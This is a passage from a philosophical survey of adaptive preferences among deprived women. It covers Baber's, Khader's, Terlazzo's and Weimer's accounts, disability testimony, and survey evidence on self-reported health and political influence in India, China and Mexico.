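Nobody is offering Jayamma a better job, so she keeps the one she has and doesn't get upset about it. Her calm is a sensible way of avoiding the worst of her three options, and it isn't evidence that she would turn down the best. A *preferentist*, someone who thinks that people are better off when they get what they rank higher, can therefore say that she would be better off with a better job, without relying on Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

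Baber gives a similar account of Vasanti, who thought she had to choose between a home with beatings and no home. She would always have preferred a home without beatings, and when her family took her back, contrary to custom, she learned that she could have one. The women of Andhra Pradesh likewise learned that it was worth asking officials for clean water. Baber doubts they would ever have told a visitor that they disliked clean water.

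She thinks preferences really did change in Stockholm in 1973, when bank robbers held several employees hostage. The hostages rejected help from the authorities and defended their captors even after they were free. One begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Nussbaum's women, by contrast, took opportunities when they came.

Baber finds it patronizing and insulting to say that poor women have damaged preferences, and thinks this diagnosis leads to the wrong kind of help. People who accept it will try to raise the women's consciousness, whereas Baber would give them money and provide public goods such as roads and reliable electricity.

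Baber seems right about Jayamma's wages. She complains that Nussbaum is speculating about what Jayamma thought her rights were. Her own claim that Jayamma would gladly take a better job is also speculation, but it is much more likely to be true. It is harder to tell whether she is right about women's moral views. In one survey she quotes, 96 percent of Rwandan women said that wife-beating can be justified. She suggests that many women in such surveys are reporting the local rules, not endorsing them, and that they would answer differently if they knew how people live elsewhere. The share of Nigerian women who thought that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. Research Baber cites found that women with more schooling and wealth were more likely to reject wife-beating. But in many of the countries studied, women with paid work were no more likely to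 reject it than other women. This does not fit well with Sen's expectation that earnings would make women more aware of their own interests.

But it is one thing for a woman to learn that her family will take her back, and another to learn that people elsewhere think a husband has no right to hit his wife. If she comes to agree with those people, she has changed her mind about what is right, and Nussbaum could say she has lost an adaptive preference. If Baber counts this as new information, she and Nussbaum may be describing the same change in different words. Baber allows that some fully informed women might still prefer a code that subordinates them. It is hard to see how anyone would identify these women, since an observer can nearly always say that a woman has not learned enough about the alternatives.

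Baber's theory also cannot easily explain why Jayamma is badly off, rather than just less well off than she could be. On this theory preference rankings have no top, so everyone would prefer something better than what they have. Baber says she would like limitless wealth and complete idleness. She accepts that preferentism is only a theory of what is better for a person, and suggests adding a principle of fairness, such as giving priority to whoever is worst off. To apply that principle, she has to know whether Jayamma is worse off than a professor in San Diego. Jayamma clearly is, but their two separate rankings don't show this without a common scale, such as income or health, which is what Sen and Nussbaum were looking for.

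### What the public thinks of a woman who stays

According to some feminist theories, a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational, lacking in autonomy or untrue to her identity, while according to others, accepting it can be a sound response to the alternatives she has. In *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives*, Chakrabarty, Eskins, Feiertag and colleagues (2024) described a case resembling Vasanti's, in which a woman endures domestic violence, and asked members of the public what they made of her attitudes, what she ought to do and who was to blame.

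Respondents often thought that the woman had adapted, but tended to regard her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Attitudes like these varied with respondents' gender and political orientation. The researchers also varied the story's cultural setting and found that this had no effect.

The last result is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries, as Narayan does, that people see women in other cultures as dupes. But respondents who know they ought not to stereotype foreigners may take care not to do so in a survey. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, note that the limitations of surveys and invented cases have made researchers more interested in other methods.

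Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only what people think about such a woman, and they could be wrong. Most Victorian husbands would probably have said that wives were free. An invented case also can't settle the disagreement between Baber and Nussbaum, which is about what real women would do if they had better options. The tendency to blame the victim is a danger for the sceptics too. Someone who hears that a beaten woman is choosing rationally and freely may conclude that the beatings are partly her own fault. Baber's account doesn't support that conclusion, because it explains the woman's choice by how bad her other options were.

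### Whether adaptation is what is wrong

Dorsey objects to the whole category of adaptive preferences, which philosophers often treat as a reason to revise theories that respect people's preferences. He argues that if such a preference is bad, something other than adaptation explains why.

One can test whether adaptation makes a preference worrying by changing one feature of a case at a time. A woman might want to hand all her earnings to her husband because she has never been able to do anything else with them. Her neighbour might want to do the same, though she always had a choice and got the idea from a book. If the first woman's preference is worrying because it leaves her penniless and at her husband's mercy, her neighbour's is just as worrying. A man who loses his sight might come to prefer the radio to television. His preference has adapted, but nobody thinks that makes it worse. In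 both cases, adaptation seems to make no difference to whether the preference is worrying.

Elster could reply that adaptation might matter only in combination with something else, as some medicines are dangerous only with alcohol. A nun's wish to give up her income might deserve more respect than a wife's if the nun had other choices and the wife had none. A more modest reply is that even if adaptation never makes a preference bad, it can make the preference poor evidence, which is all Mill needed to show about the wife's contentment.

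This modest reply raises a problem of symmetry. Suppose that the contented wife has a great-granddaughter who goes to university, earns her own living and is glad of it. Her teachers praised independence, and her friends would be baffled if she wanted to obey a husband. She too has learned to like the life that was available to her. An opponent of women's emancipation could dismiss her satisfaction in the same words a feminist uses to dismiss the wife's. If adaptation alone discredits the wife's testimony, it equally discredits her great-granddaughter's.

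### Disabled people who say that they are doing well

Elizabeth Barnes has made a similar argument about disability, which Marsh (2019), in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, sets out and criticizes. When disabled people say that they are happy and value being disabled, others often reply that they have merely adapted to a misfortune. Barnes points out that the same reply could explain away a gay person's happiness, or a woman's happiness with being a woman. She also complains that on Nussbaum's conception of adaptive preferences, a critic can call a preference for disability adaptive only by assuming that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute.

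Barnes adds that people have often been wrong about how well members of minorities live. In the 1950s, most people thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. She regards much of the disbelief disabled people face as *testimonial injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice.

Marsh agrees with much of this but thinks it proves less than it seems to. A woman who has been deaf from birth is an authority on whether she likes her life, but much less of one on whether she would have been happier as a hearing person, because she has never been one. A hearing man who is sure he would be less happy if he were deaf is guessing too. Disabled people also disagree among themselves, and some say they hate the condition itself, not just how other people treat them. In one survey Marsh cites, 58 percent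 of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped.

Marsh also doubts that the comparison with gay people would persuade a determined critic. The critic can say that being blind is a misfortune and being gay is not, and so apply the adaptation argument only to blind people. But the critic then needs some other reason to think that blindness is a misfortune, which seems to support Dorsey.

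Marsh argues that a critic who distrusts disabled people's judgment of their own lives because they have adapted should also distrust her own. Everyone adapts to illness, disappointment and the knowledge that they will eventually lose everything they have. If adaptation makes disabled people poor judges of their lives, it probably does the same to everyone else.

However, a contented wife in Mill's England had a husband who benefited from her contentment and could punish her for complaining. Most disabled people are not in that position. A blind woman who says she hates being blind may get unwanted sympathy, but usually nobody has a stake in silencing her. We therefore have less reason to doubt that she means it when she says she is happy.

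### How to break the symmetry

The same difference applies to the great-granddaughter, who can say she would rather be a housewife and lose little more than the good opinion of some friends. Her praise for her own life is therefore better evidence that she likes it than the Victorian wife's was, even if both women are equally prone to adapt.

She has most of her ancestor's options as well as her own. She can marry, stay at home and do as her husband says, whereas the Victorian wife could not become a doctor however much she wanted to. But some parts of the old arrangement have gone. Husbands in general no longer feel obliged to support obedient wives, and a woman cannot change that by obeying her own husband. Kandiyoti argues that women often resisted the end of classic patriarchy because they were losing its protection and getting nothing to replace it.

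Differences in information are less decisive than one might hope. The wife knew nothing about modern careers, and the great-granddaughter knows about Victorian marriage mostly from people who disapprove of it. Women who have lived through the change have better information and may still disagree. Kandiyoti cites figures from China, where suicide rates among women used to be highest for the young, especially new brides. From the 1930s the rate rose sharply among women over 45. Margery Wolf, who compiled the figures, connected this rise with sons' new freedom to choose their own wives, which took away the authority that older women had waited for. Both the brides and the mothers-in-law knew the old system well, but they had different things to lose.

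The best reply is to compare how far people adapt in each direction. Nussbaum hinted at this when she predicted that people who have the central capabilities would not want to give them up. Suppose that 60 out of 100 women who live in seclusion approve of it, and that 95 out of 100 similar women who live freely approve of that. Suppose also that they answer honestly, and that nobody simply wants whatever she hasn't got. Then each group of 100 must be made up like this:

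| | In seclusion | In freedom | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who like whatever they have | Approve | Approve | 55 |
| Women who prefer freedom either way | Object | Approve | 40 |
| Women who prefer seclusion either way | Approve | Object | 5 |

The opponent of emancipation is right that the 55 who like whatever they have provide no evidence about which life is better. But among the women whose opinions do not depend on where they live, 40 prefer freedom and 5 prefer seclusion. If 10 of the secluded women who said they approved were afraid to object, the true figures are 50 and 5. Had 80 percent approved in both groups, the survey would have supported neither side. The numbers are invented, and real researchers would struggle to find two groups of women who were alike in everything else. Still, the example shows that the evidence from two groups can be unequal even when adaptation is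 widespread in both.

### The woman who would not choose otherwise

The sceptics' case is convincing for Vasanti, who left once she could, and for the Pirzada women who complain about the burqa. It is weaker for a woman who understands the alternatives, could safely take one of them and still prefers to obey. Baber thinks such women are rare, but her evidence is mostly that the women in Nussbaum's stories took opportunities when they had them. Vasanti had already left her husband when Nussbaum met her. Women who were offered the same help and stayed at home are less likely to appear in a book about women's development.

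If such a woman exists, Baber has to say that the woman is better off obeying, because she prefers to. Baber gives autonomy no value of its own. She suggests that people may do better to deceive themselves as the fox does than to plan their characters as Elster recommends, since self-deception takes less effort. Suppose a husband slowly trained his wife until she preferred obedience to every alternative. A preferentist could object to the training if the wife had preferred not to undergo it, but once it had worked, the preferentist would have no reason to think that she would be better off free.

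Narayan would say others should respect the woman's choice. That is a good answer to a government that wants to force her to live differently, but it doesn't settle whether her marriage is good for her or whether the rules that shaped it are fair. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, separates these questions by distinguishing adaptive preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy. Begon holds that both kinds lack autonomy, but only the first is irrational.

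The wife might therefore be sensible in wanting to obey, and legislators would still be wrong to cite her as a reason for denying other women property. This removes much of the insult that Baber objects to, because nobody has to call the wife irrational to change the law. The argument is less useful to a friend or an aid worker, who wants to know whether the wife herself is missing anything.

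## Khader on deprivation without damaged judgement

Khader writes mainly for aid workers. Her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, is about when and how public institutions should step in where oppressed women seem to prefer the arrangements that keep them deprived. She grants the sceptics that most of these women reason well about the options they have. But she thinks some people's preferences help keep them deprived, and that anyone who wants to help has to be able to recognize this without treating them as fools.

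### The definition

The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Khader's definition in full. In slightly plainer words, a preference is adaptive when:

1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing,
2. she formed it in conditions that did not favour basic flourishing, and
3. we believe that others might persuade her to change it if she examined it and had better conditions to live in.

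Basic flourishing is a minimum of human well-being that Khader thinks people of different cultures can agree on. Including it in the definition of adaptive preferences keeps harmless adaptation out. In her 2018 chapter *Adaptive preferences*, Khader notes that a musician may play the oud and not the sitar because of where she grew up, and that someone who moves near a lake may give up baseball for swimming. Being taught by society to want less does not matter by itself either. For example, citizens who settle for cheaper cars so that their taxes can pay for schools do not need to be rescued.

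The clause about conditions excludes people who harm themselves while living comfortably. A banker who climbs dangerous mountains may be shortening his life, but he acquired the taste in good conditions. Khader has since called for work on how luxury distorts the preferences of the powerful, which would need a different definition. In her existing definition, Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she does not want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. This leaves the link between conditions and preference rather loose, since a poor woman might dislike school for reasons unrelated to poverty. Under the last clause, her preference is not adaptive if she would still dislike school after a fair chance at it. Nor is the preference of a woman who fasts for religious reasons and would keep fasting if she had plenty of food.

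Khader drops most of Elster's requirements for an adaptive preference. The person need not be irrational or unaware of what has happened to her, and she need not ever have wanted the thing she now does without. Khader's definition can therefore cover a woman who has never experienced what she is deprived of, while Elster's could not.

The last clause has more than one wording, and the wording affects which preferences count as adaptive. Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, quotes a version about the past, on which we do not think the person would have formed the preference in good conditions. In the 2018 chapter, the test is whether she would reverse it once her conditions improved. Suppose a woman of sixty learned as a girl that wives eat last. She would never have come to believe this in a fairer household, but neither plentiful food nor argument will change her mind now. Her preference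 is adaptive on the version Lemay quotes but not on the other two. Khader's practical aims favour the wordings about the future, because an aid worker cannot give anyone a different childhood. But those wordings would exclude the most thoroughly trained of Mill's wives, because better conditions would not undo their training.

### Why she does not use autonomy

Elster and Colburn both thought that adaptation was a problem for autonomy. This view appeals to anyone who worries about paternalism, because if a preference is not really a woman's own, an outsider who questions it is not telling her how to live. Khader (2009) used examples from development work to argue that this approach picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance.

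Treating a lack of reflection as the mark of an adaptive preference counts some harmless preferences and misses some harmful ones. People eat strawberries instead of yogurt without thinking about it, and nobody minds. Meanwhile, some women have thought hard about customs that harm them and have built their lives around those customs. A woman who believes that husbands should beat unruly wives may make it her goal not to be unruly, and pursue it with skill. She is unsafe even though she has reflected and acts on her values.

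Khader also objects that the diagnosis encourages outsiders to discount what deprived women say. An essay in The Philosopher warns of the same danger.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that Khader's argument from disrespect derives a metaphysical conclusion from moral premises. It may be insulting or useless to tell a woman that she lacks autonomy, but she may still lack it. This objection seems right, but it does not address Khader's other argument, the factual claim that many of these preferences are reflective. The reviewer also complains that if nothing is wrong with the women's autonomy, they will need outsiders to rescue them. This is less convincing, because women whose judgement is sound are better placed to campaign for themselves, and Khader thinks that taking part in public life may be especially important for overcoming adaptive preferences.

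Using flourishing as the test makes Khader a *perfectionist*, someone who holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionists are often seen as bossy, so she restricts the standard in several ways. It covers only the basics, and nobody should have to accept a particular religion or theory of knowledge to agree with it. It is also vague. An aid worker can know what is wrong with a preference without knowing what should replace it. Opponents of severe female genital cutting, for instance, may do better to help a community create a new coming-of-age ritual than to abolish the ritual. And people from different cultures have to work out the standard together in real discussions, so that it does not rest on one philosopher's intuitions, as Jaggar complained that Nussbaum's list did. Khader mentions human rights as an example of values that remain controversial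 but no longer belong to any one culture.

### What aid workers get wrong

Much of the book is about how people mistake reasonable preferences for adaptive ones. Khader calls one such mistake *psychologizing the structural*. For example, an aid worker might see a woman accept a bad job and infer that she thinks she deserves nothing better, when she is making the best of a bad situation. Baber makes this complaint about Nussbaum's treatment of Jayamma, and Khader largely accepts it.

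Another mistake is to overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on someone. Khader's example is a woman who has sex without a condom, although she knows she may catch HIV, because refusing would anger her husband, who supports her and might hurt her. An observer who thinks only about her health will conclude that she does not value it or cannot stand up for herself. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the example odd, since the woman is simply choosing to risk dying later rather than starve or be assaulted now. On that reading, the example describes another bad situation rather than a separate mistake. Treating trade-offs separately is still useful, though, because it directs the aid worker to what the woman gets in return. If she could get income and safety some other way, she could protect her health as well.

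Lemay describes a case from Bangladesh in which Nussbaum seems to have missed a trade-off. Women in one community did not take part in a literacy programme, and Nussbaum concluded that they did not value education. The political scientist Brooke Ackerly found that the women did value education, but were giving up their own to put their children's first and make their families more secure.

Aid workers can also confuse difference with deprivation. A visitor who has always lived alone might pity a woman who shares a house with twelve relatives, though she regards their company as the best thing in her life. The vagueness of Khader's standard is supposed to help here, since it allows for ways of flourishing the visitor has never seen.

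Similar misreadings persist. *Excluding themselves from development?* (2025), a study of how women farmers in Ethiopia talk about care work, reports that development circles still treat women's lack of enthusiasm largely as a problem to fix.

### Four women who eat last

In later work, Khader sorted adaptive preferences into four kinds. As Lemay presents them, the person has internalized her oppression in the "paradigmatic" cases, and her outlook is mostly intact in the other three kinds. The table illustrates all four with Sen's underfed wife, using invented reasons and remedies.

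| Kind | Why she eats less than her husband | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigmatic | She thinks she deserves less than he does, of food and of everything else | Long acquaintance with people who think otherwise, and a life in which she counts for more |
| Selective distortion | She thinks men should eat first, but is critical of other customs and expects her share of the money | Talking with her about why food should be different |
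| Forced trade-off | She wants more, but needs to keep his favour | Income or property of her own |
| Misinformation | She believes that eating little makes childbirth safer | A visit from a midwife |

Khader suspects that paradigmatic cases are rare, but even in those she does not regard the woman as a dupe. She borrows Sen's idea of a "positionally objective" view, one that any rational person with the same social position and experience would form.

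It is unclear whether the woman in the third row belongs in the table. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that forced trade-offs are not adaptive preferences, and reserves the term for certain psychological traits. Its example is a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees marriage to a man with money as the girl's only chance of survival. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly asks why, if the right response is to change the conditions and leave the preference alone, we should call the preference adaptive instead of just saying that the woman made a choice under bad conditions.

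The critics seem to be right about the terminology. Almost anyone would prefer the marriage to her child's death, and it is misleading to use the same term for that preference and for a belief that wives deserve beatings. Khader's definition covers trade-offs more or less automatically, because people who are forced to give up one good for another will usually stop doing so once they can have both. She could answer that an aid worker does not know at the start which of the four cases in the table she is facing. A term that covers all four at least gives her a reason to investigate before she tries to correct anyone's thinking.

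### Working through the case

Suppose the aid worker arrives in a South Asian village where the wives eat last and least. They look thin and own nothing, and she guesses that they would eat more if they could do so safely. Every clause of Khader's definition seems to apply, but so far she has only a suspicion, and her next step is to ask the wives.

The economist Bina Agarwal, whose work Khader relies on here, disputed Sen's view that such women had come to believe they deserved less. The women ate and picnicked in secret. Some pretended to be possessed by a spirit, which gave them access to forbidden foods. They behaved like good wives in front of their husbands because their access to food and much else depended on the men's favour. They were weighing a fairer share today against long-term access to food and the other benefits of belonging to a family.

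The aid worker will learn this only if the women trust her. If she questions them in front of their husbands, she will hear what Mill's visitor heard. She should also check whether the secret meals give the women enough nutrition, since a woman can eat in secret every day and still be anaemic.

Then she and the women deliberate. She contributes the view that everyone needs enough to eat, and the women contribute their knowledge of what would happen if they demanded it at dinner. Khader wants people in their position to help decide both what the problem is and what to do about it. Khader expects the resulting plans to be more effective as well as more respectful. The women in this village might decide that the problem is their dependence on men, and ask for help getting land or wages of their own.

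Khader warns against assuming that the remedy is psychological, since a course to raise self-esteem would do little for women who already think the custom unfair. If the women get land and one still eats last, the aid worker has somewhat more reason to think that this woman believes she deserves less. Even then, the aid worker can start from other things the woman wants for herself, because Khader holds that people who fail to want their own good usually do so only in some respects.

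Changing conditions can also do harm. Khader describes a woman whose husband becomes more violent because she earns more, and concludes that income empowers women only if it leads to greater flourishing. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this makes the victim's empowerment depend on other people's violence, and that the answer is to both raise her income and reduce the violence. Khader could accept this, because she thinks flourishing has many parts.

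### Whether outsiders still decide

The women in this example have a large say, but the aid worker chose the village and came with a standard in mind. Terlazzo thinks her criticism of Nussbaum therefore applies to Khader too. Khader rules out coercion, so women may live by their own convictions. But Terlazzo doubts that any perfectionist can also recognize those convictions as valuable when they conflict with the official standard.

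Khader has a better answer than Nussbaum. If a deprived woman would still reject schooling after having a real chance at it, Khader's definition does not count her preference as adaptive, and she is treated the same as a privileged woman who rejects it. But until she has had that chance, other people have to guess whether she would reject it. The standard also remains in place, so a perfectionist will still think she is worse off without the schooling.

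More fundamentally, Lemay doubts that people of different cultures share a conception of the good at all. She is influenced by the anthropologists Saba Mahmood and Lila Abu-Lughod, whose work she reads as a challenge to feminists who claim to speak for women everywhere. She also points out that Khader never says exactly what basic flourishing includes. This protects Khader from critics' objections to Nussbaum's list, but it makes her standard less informative. Lemay would keep the concept of adaptive preference but stop defining it by a cross-cultural good. In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power*, Khader (2017) rejects relativism and resists the conclusion that feminists who recognize other women's agency must keep quiet about those women's oppression.

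The vagueness does little harm in the village case, because hardly anyone denies that people need enough food. It matters much more for the comfortable Victorian wife, who eats well and has a gentle husband and neighbours who respect her. If basic flourishing includes having a say in how one lives, her wish to obey is inconsistent with it. If it includes only such things as food, health and safety, her wish is consistent with it and Khader's concept does not apply to her. The more Khader adds to the minimum, the harder it will be for people of different cultures to agree on it. A standard minimal enough for everyone to accept may therefore be of little help in judging the contentment of people whose ruler looks after them well.

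### Whether anyone can check the prediction

Khader's last clause requires a prediction that aid workers could partly test. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 wives in one group of villages get their own land, while 100 similar wives elsewhere do not. At the start, all of them say that wives should eat last. Two years later, 50 of the women with land have changed their minds, and so have 20 of the others. Land seems to have made the difference for about 30 women, though even a result this clear would leave many questions unanswered.

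It would not settle why the 50 landowners did not change. Their preference may never have been adaptive, land may not have been enough, or two years may have been too short. As with Mill's proposed trial, no result can count against the aid worker unless she says in advance which improvements she means and how long they should take.

The women who did change are not perfect evidence either. Some may be telling the aid worker what she wants to hear, particularly if she influences who gets land next. That influence would make the discussion unequal even if she conducted it respectfully.

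Some evidence also counts against expecting too much from better conditions. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses poor women who still preferred a subordinate position after receiving small loans meant to free them from it. It argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains one important version of this, and looks for an explanation in theories about people's need for recognition. If a woman's community esteems her for obeying, a loan may simply help her become more successful as an obedient wife. Khader could say that the woman still lacks a way to earn esteem without obeying, so her conditions have not improved in the respect that matters. That may well be true, but replies of this kind make the prediction hard to refute.

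### Judging the options instead of the preference

In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) tries to avoid judging what people want. She returns to autonomy but places the requirement on a person's options. A preference is autonomous only if the person had genuinely valuable alternatives and kept the preference after reflecting on them. The thing preferred need not have any value. If two women both had a real chance at schooling, thought it over and declined, both preferences are autonomous.

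This is easier to check than Khader's clause because it concerns what a woman has done with good options, not what she would do with them. But someone still has to decide which options are valuable. It also seems to cover too much. A woman with no good alternatives may want something harmless, or may want to learn to read, and it would be strange to treat those wishes as suspect because nobody offered her anything else.

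Weimer (2017), in *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences*, argues for combining the two accounts. He points out that Khader treats a harmful preference as really a woman's own, and not adaptive, if she would keep it even in good conditions, although it harms her just as much. If flourishing were all that mattered, her willingness to keep it would be irrelevant. Exempting such preferences makes sense only if it matters in itself that people decide for themselves what to want, which is a reason of autonomy. This seems right, and it suggests that Khader has been relying on autonomy all along.

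Weimer outlines two mixed theories. In both, others may question a preference only if it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person had no live alternative, meaning one that she was aware of and could seriously imagine adopting. The first theory also requires the alternative to be truly valuable, while the second requires only that she think it worth considering. He gives the example of a depressed man who does not want to seek help. If the man has alternatives that he takes seriously, then under the second theory others may not question his preference, even if all those alternatives are bad. Weimer thinks the first theory would be more useful politically, but he chooses the second because he thinks it shows more respect for agency and that such respect should come first.

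That choice creates a problem for people under domination. Imagine a girl who seriously considers entering a convent but decides to marry instead. Her live alternative to obeying a husband was obeying an abbess. On the theory Weimer favours, her preference is her own and outsiders should not question it. A ruler could meet the same condition by offering his subjects two kinds of obedience, provided they found both worth considering. The first theory would let us object that neither option was good enough, but we would then again be deciding for other people what is valuable.

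### When the adapted thing is a value

The word "preference" covers several states of mind, and *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes replacing it with four terms: beliefs, choices, desires and values. A wife who eats last may believe that women need less food. She may choose a small helping to avoid a quarrel, or have lost the desire for a larger one. Or she may value self-denial and think it makes her a good wife.

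Values are harder to change safely than beliefs or choices. An aid worker can correct a false belief without much upset, and a choice may change as soon as the quarrel is no longer a danger. But the article, which supports Khader's general approach, warns that a person's sense of who she is and what her life means depends on her values. Trying to change them is likely to leave her in conflict with herself, distressed and less able to act. The problem is worst with sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important. Merely comparing such a value with anything else violates it. If family honour is sacred to the wife, asking her to weigh it against a proper dinner may hurt her, however politely the aid worker asks, so deliberation, Khader's main safeguard, can itself do harm.

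This is a good reason for caution, and another reason to change people's conditions before trying to change their minds, but it should not become a reason to leave everything as it is. The more thoroughly a husband or ruler has trained people to value their obedience, the more it will hurt them to give it up, so he could cite that harm to defend the training. An outsider can often avoid the problem by making more food or money available without asking anyone to renounce anything.

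How much harm to expect depends partly on how deeply people can hold values they acquired in deprivation. *Adaptive preferences versus internalization in deprivation* (2024) finds that two bodies of theory make opposite assumptions about this. Capability theorists assume that deprived people can fully internalize a value, making it their own, while self-determination theorists, who offer a psychological account of motivation, assume that they cannot. The wife's devotion to eating last may be sincere and fully her own if the capability theorists are right, but if the psychologists are right, it may be shallower than it looks, and giving it up might harm her less than the 2020 article suggests.

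## Evidence on whether the contentment is real and lasting

Most disputes about contented subordinates depend partly on facts, such as how firmly a village wife believes that she should eat last. Mill and Baber think that many women say they accept things they dislike. Sen and Nussbaum think that some women have stopped noticing what they lack, or never thought it wrong to go without. Khader expects many such women to change their minds once their conditions improve.

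These views lead to different predictions. A woman who is hiding her discontent should talk differently to people she trusts and start complaining soon after it becomes safe. A woman who has adapted should say the same thing to everybody, at least until she gets new options or sees other women living differently. A woman who simply likes her life should go on liking it even then. Most studies test only a small part of these predictions, and some of the most cited fit more than one view.

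### The widows of Singur

Writers on adaptation often cite a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted it in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, and Lal and Seal published the report as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Sen later picked out widows' and widowers' answers about their own health.

Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that 45.6 percent of the widowers surveyed in India described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", while only 2.5 percent of the widows did. None of the widows chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective of the two answers. Indian widows tend to be especially deprived of food and health care, so one would expect them to complain more than the men. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction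 with it, and that utilitarians who add up satisfaction mistake this distortion for the truth.

The difference is too large to be an accident of sampling. Even if there had been only forty widows, 2.5 percent would be one woman, and about eighteen would have had to complain to match the widowers' rate. The cause of the difference is less clear. Nussbaum points out that the widowers' reports may be distorted too, since privileged people get used to being looked after and may feel unusually discontented when the person who did it is gone. A widower who had never cooked a meal might well have felt "indifferent". Her evidence that the widows were worse off comes from research on widowhood in India generally, and she cites no medical examinations of the women at Singur.

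Survey results also depend on who answers. Sen gives an example from the same famine, in which Das asked people receiving cooked relief food which of their relatives had died, and found that more men had died than women. Relief officials were suspicious of able-bodied men, so he asked more women than men. A woman with a husband, a son and a daughter has two close male relatives and one female one, so she will tend to report more male deaths even if men and women die at the same rate. More complete figures did not support Das's finding. The answers from Singur could be misleading for a different reason, if brothers-in-law or sons spoke for some of the widows.

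In more recent surveys, older Indian widows have tended to report worse health than married women, so widowhood does not always keep women from reporting poor health. However, these surveys compare widows with married women rather than with widowers, and India had more doctors and schools by then.

The Singur survey is good evidence against measuring people's health by asking them how they feel. It doesn't help decide between Mill and Sen, because a widow who depended on her in-laws for food might have known she was ill and thought it unwise to say so, or she might have thought aches and tiredness were what a widow should expect.

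### Illness in Kerala and Bihar

Sen returned to the subject in 2002 by comparing Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest lives in India, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where people died younger and schools and clinics were poor, had one of the lowest. Americans reported the same illnesses at even higher rates than people in Kerala. Sen's explanation, quoted in *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017), is that educated people with access to doctors learn to recognize treatable conditions that others regard as natural.

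Age may explain part of the difference, because people who live longer have more time to fall ill. In Dilip's study of Kerala, as summarized by Srinivasan and colleagues, people over sixty had more than four times the odds of illness of younger adults. Suppose that 5 percent of people under sixty and 20 percent of older people report an illness. The overall rate will be 5.9 percent in a state where 6 percent of people are over sixty, and 6.8 percent where 12 percent are. The second rate is about 15 percent higher than the first, so on these invented figures age could not account for a very wide gap.

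The definition of illness also changed. Early rounds of India's National Sample Survey counted people as ill if, for instance, they had stayed in bed for at least a day or could not carry on their normal activities. Later rounds counted any departure from physical or mental well-being. Srinivasan and colleagues found that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar through these changes, although they had to assume that the rounds were comparable. This is hard to reconcile with Sen's explanation, because people don't need medical education to know whether they spent a day in bed. However, a labourer who would lose a day's wages by staying in bed may work while feverish.

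If disadvantaged people fail to notice their illnesses, those with the least education might report the fewest. Subramanian and colleagues (2009) tested this on individuals, using a national family health survey from 1998–99 and two rounds of the National Sample Survey, from 1995–96 and 2004, and found the opposite. People with no formal education had 1.49 times the odds of reporting some illness (95 percent confidence interval 1.42 to 1.56). If 10 percent of better-educated people report an illness, this means about 14 percent of uneducated people do. People with no education were also about two and a half times as likely to report sickness in the previous fifteen days as people who had studied beyond secondary school.

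Srinivasan and colleagues examined a newer round of the National Sample Survey, from the first half of 2014, and also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. By contrast, Dilip found that people in Kerala's highest spending group were 41 percent more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest. But illness can raise household spending, and Dilip thought that access to health care might be creating artificial differences between groups.

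The national results refute a strong version of Sen's claim, that disadvantage makes people report less illness than better-off people do. They are consistent with a weaker version, that disadvantage makes people notice a smaller share of their illnesses. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 uneducated people are ill and half of them notice, while 150 of every 1,000 educated people are ill and four-fifths of them notice. The uneducated will report 200 illnesses and the educated 120, even though 200 illnesses go unnoticed among the uneducated and only 30 among the educated.

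Sen's comparison was also between states, and both patterns can hold at once. In the invented example below, uneducated people report more illness than educated people in each state, but both groups report more illness in the richer state because a nearby clinic can diagnose them.

| | Uneducated people reporting illness | Educated people reporting illness | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer state | 48 of 600 (8%) | 12 of 400 (3%) | 6% |
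| Richer state | 60 of 400 (15%) | 48 of 600 (8%) | 10.8% |
| Both states | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 8.4% |

To find out how much illness people overlook, researchers would have to survey people and have doctors examine the same people. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet established how survey answers correspond to what clinicians find. Comparing the two would still show only whether people recognize that they are ill, and someone can know she is ill and be content anyway.

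### Less say than a man who suffers in silence

One check is to ask people to judge an imaginary person as well as themselves. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues used this method in China and Mexico, asking respondents how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for seventy-one years and Chinese voters had no way to vote out their government.

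The researchers also described several people who lacked clean drinking water and had different amounts of influence over it. One was a man who could not vote, thought that nobody in the government cared, and suffered in silence. Respondents rated these people on the same scale they had used for themselves. About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below this man's. After the researchers used the ratings of these people to put everyone's answers on a common scale, the Mexican respondents ranked higher in influence than the Chinese respondents.

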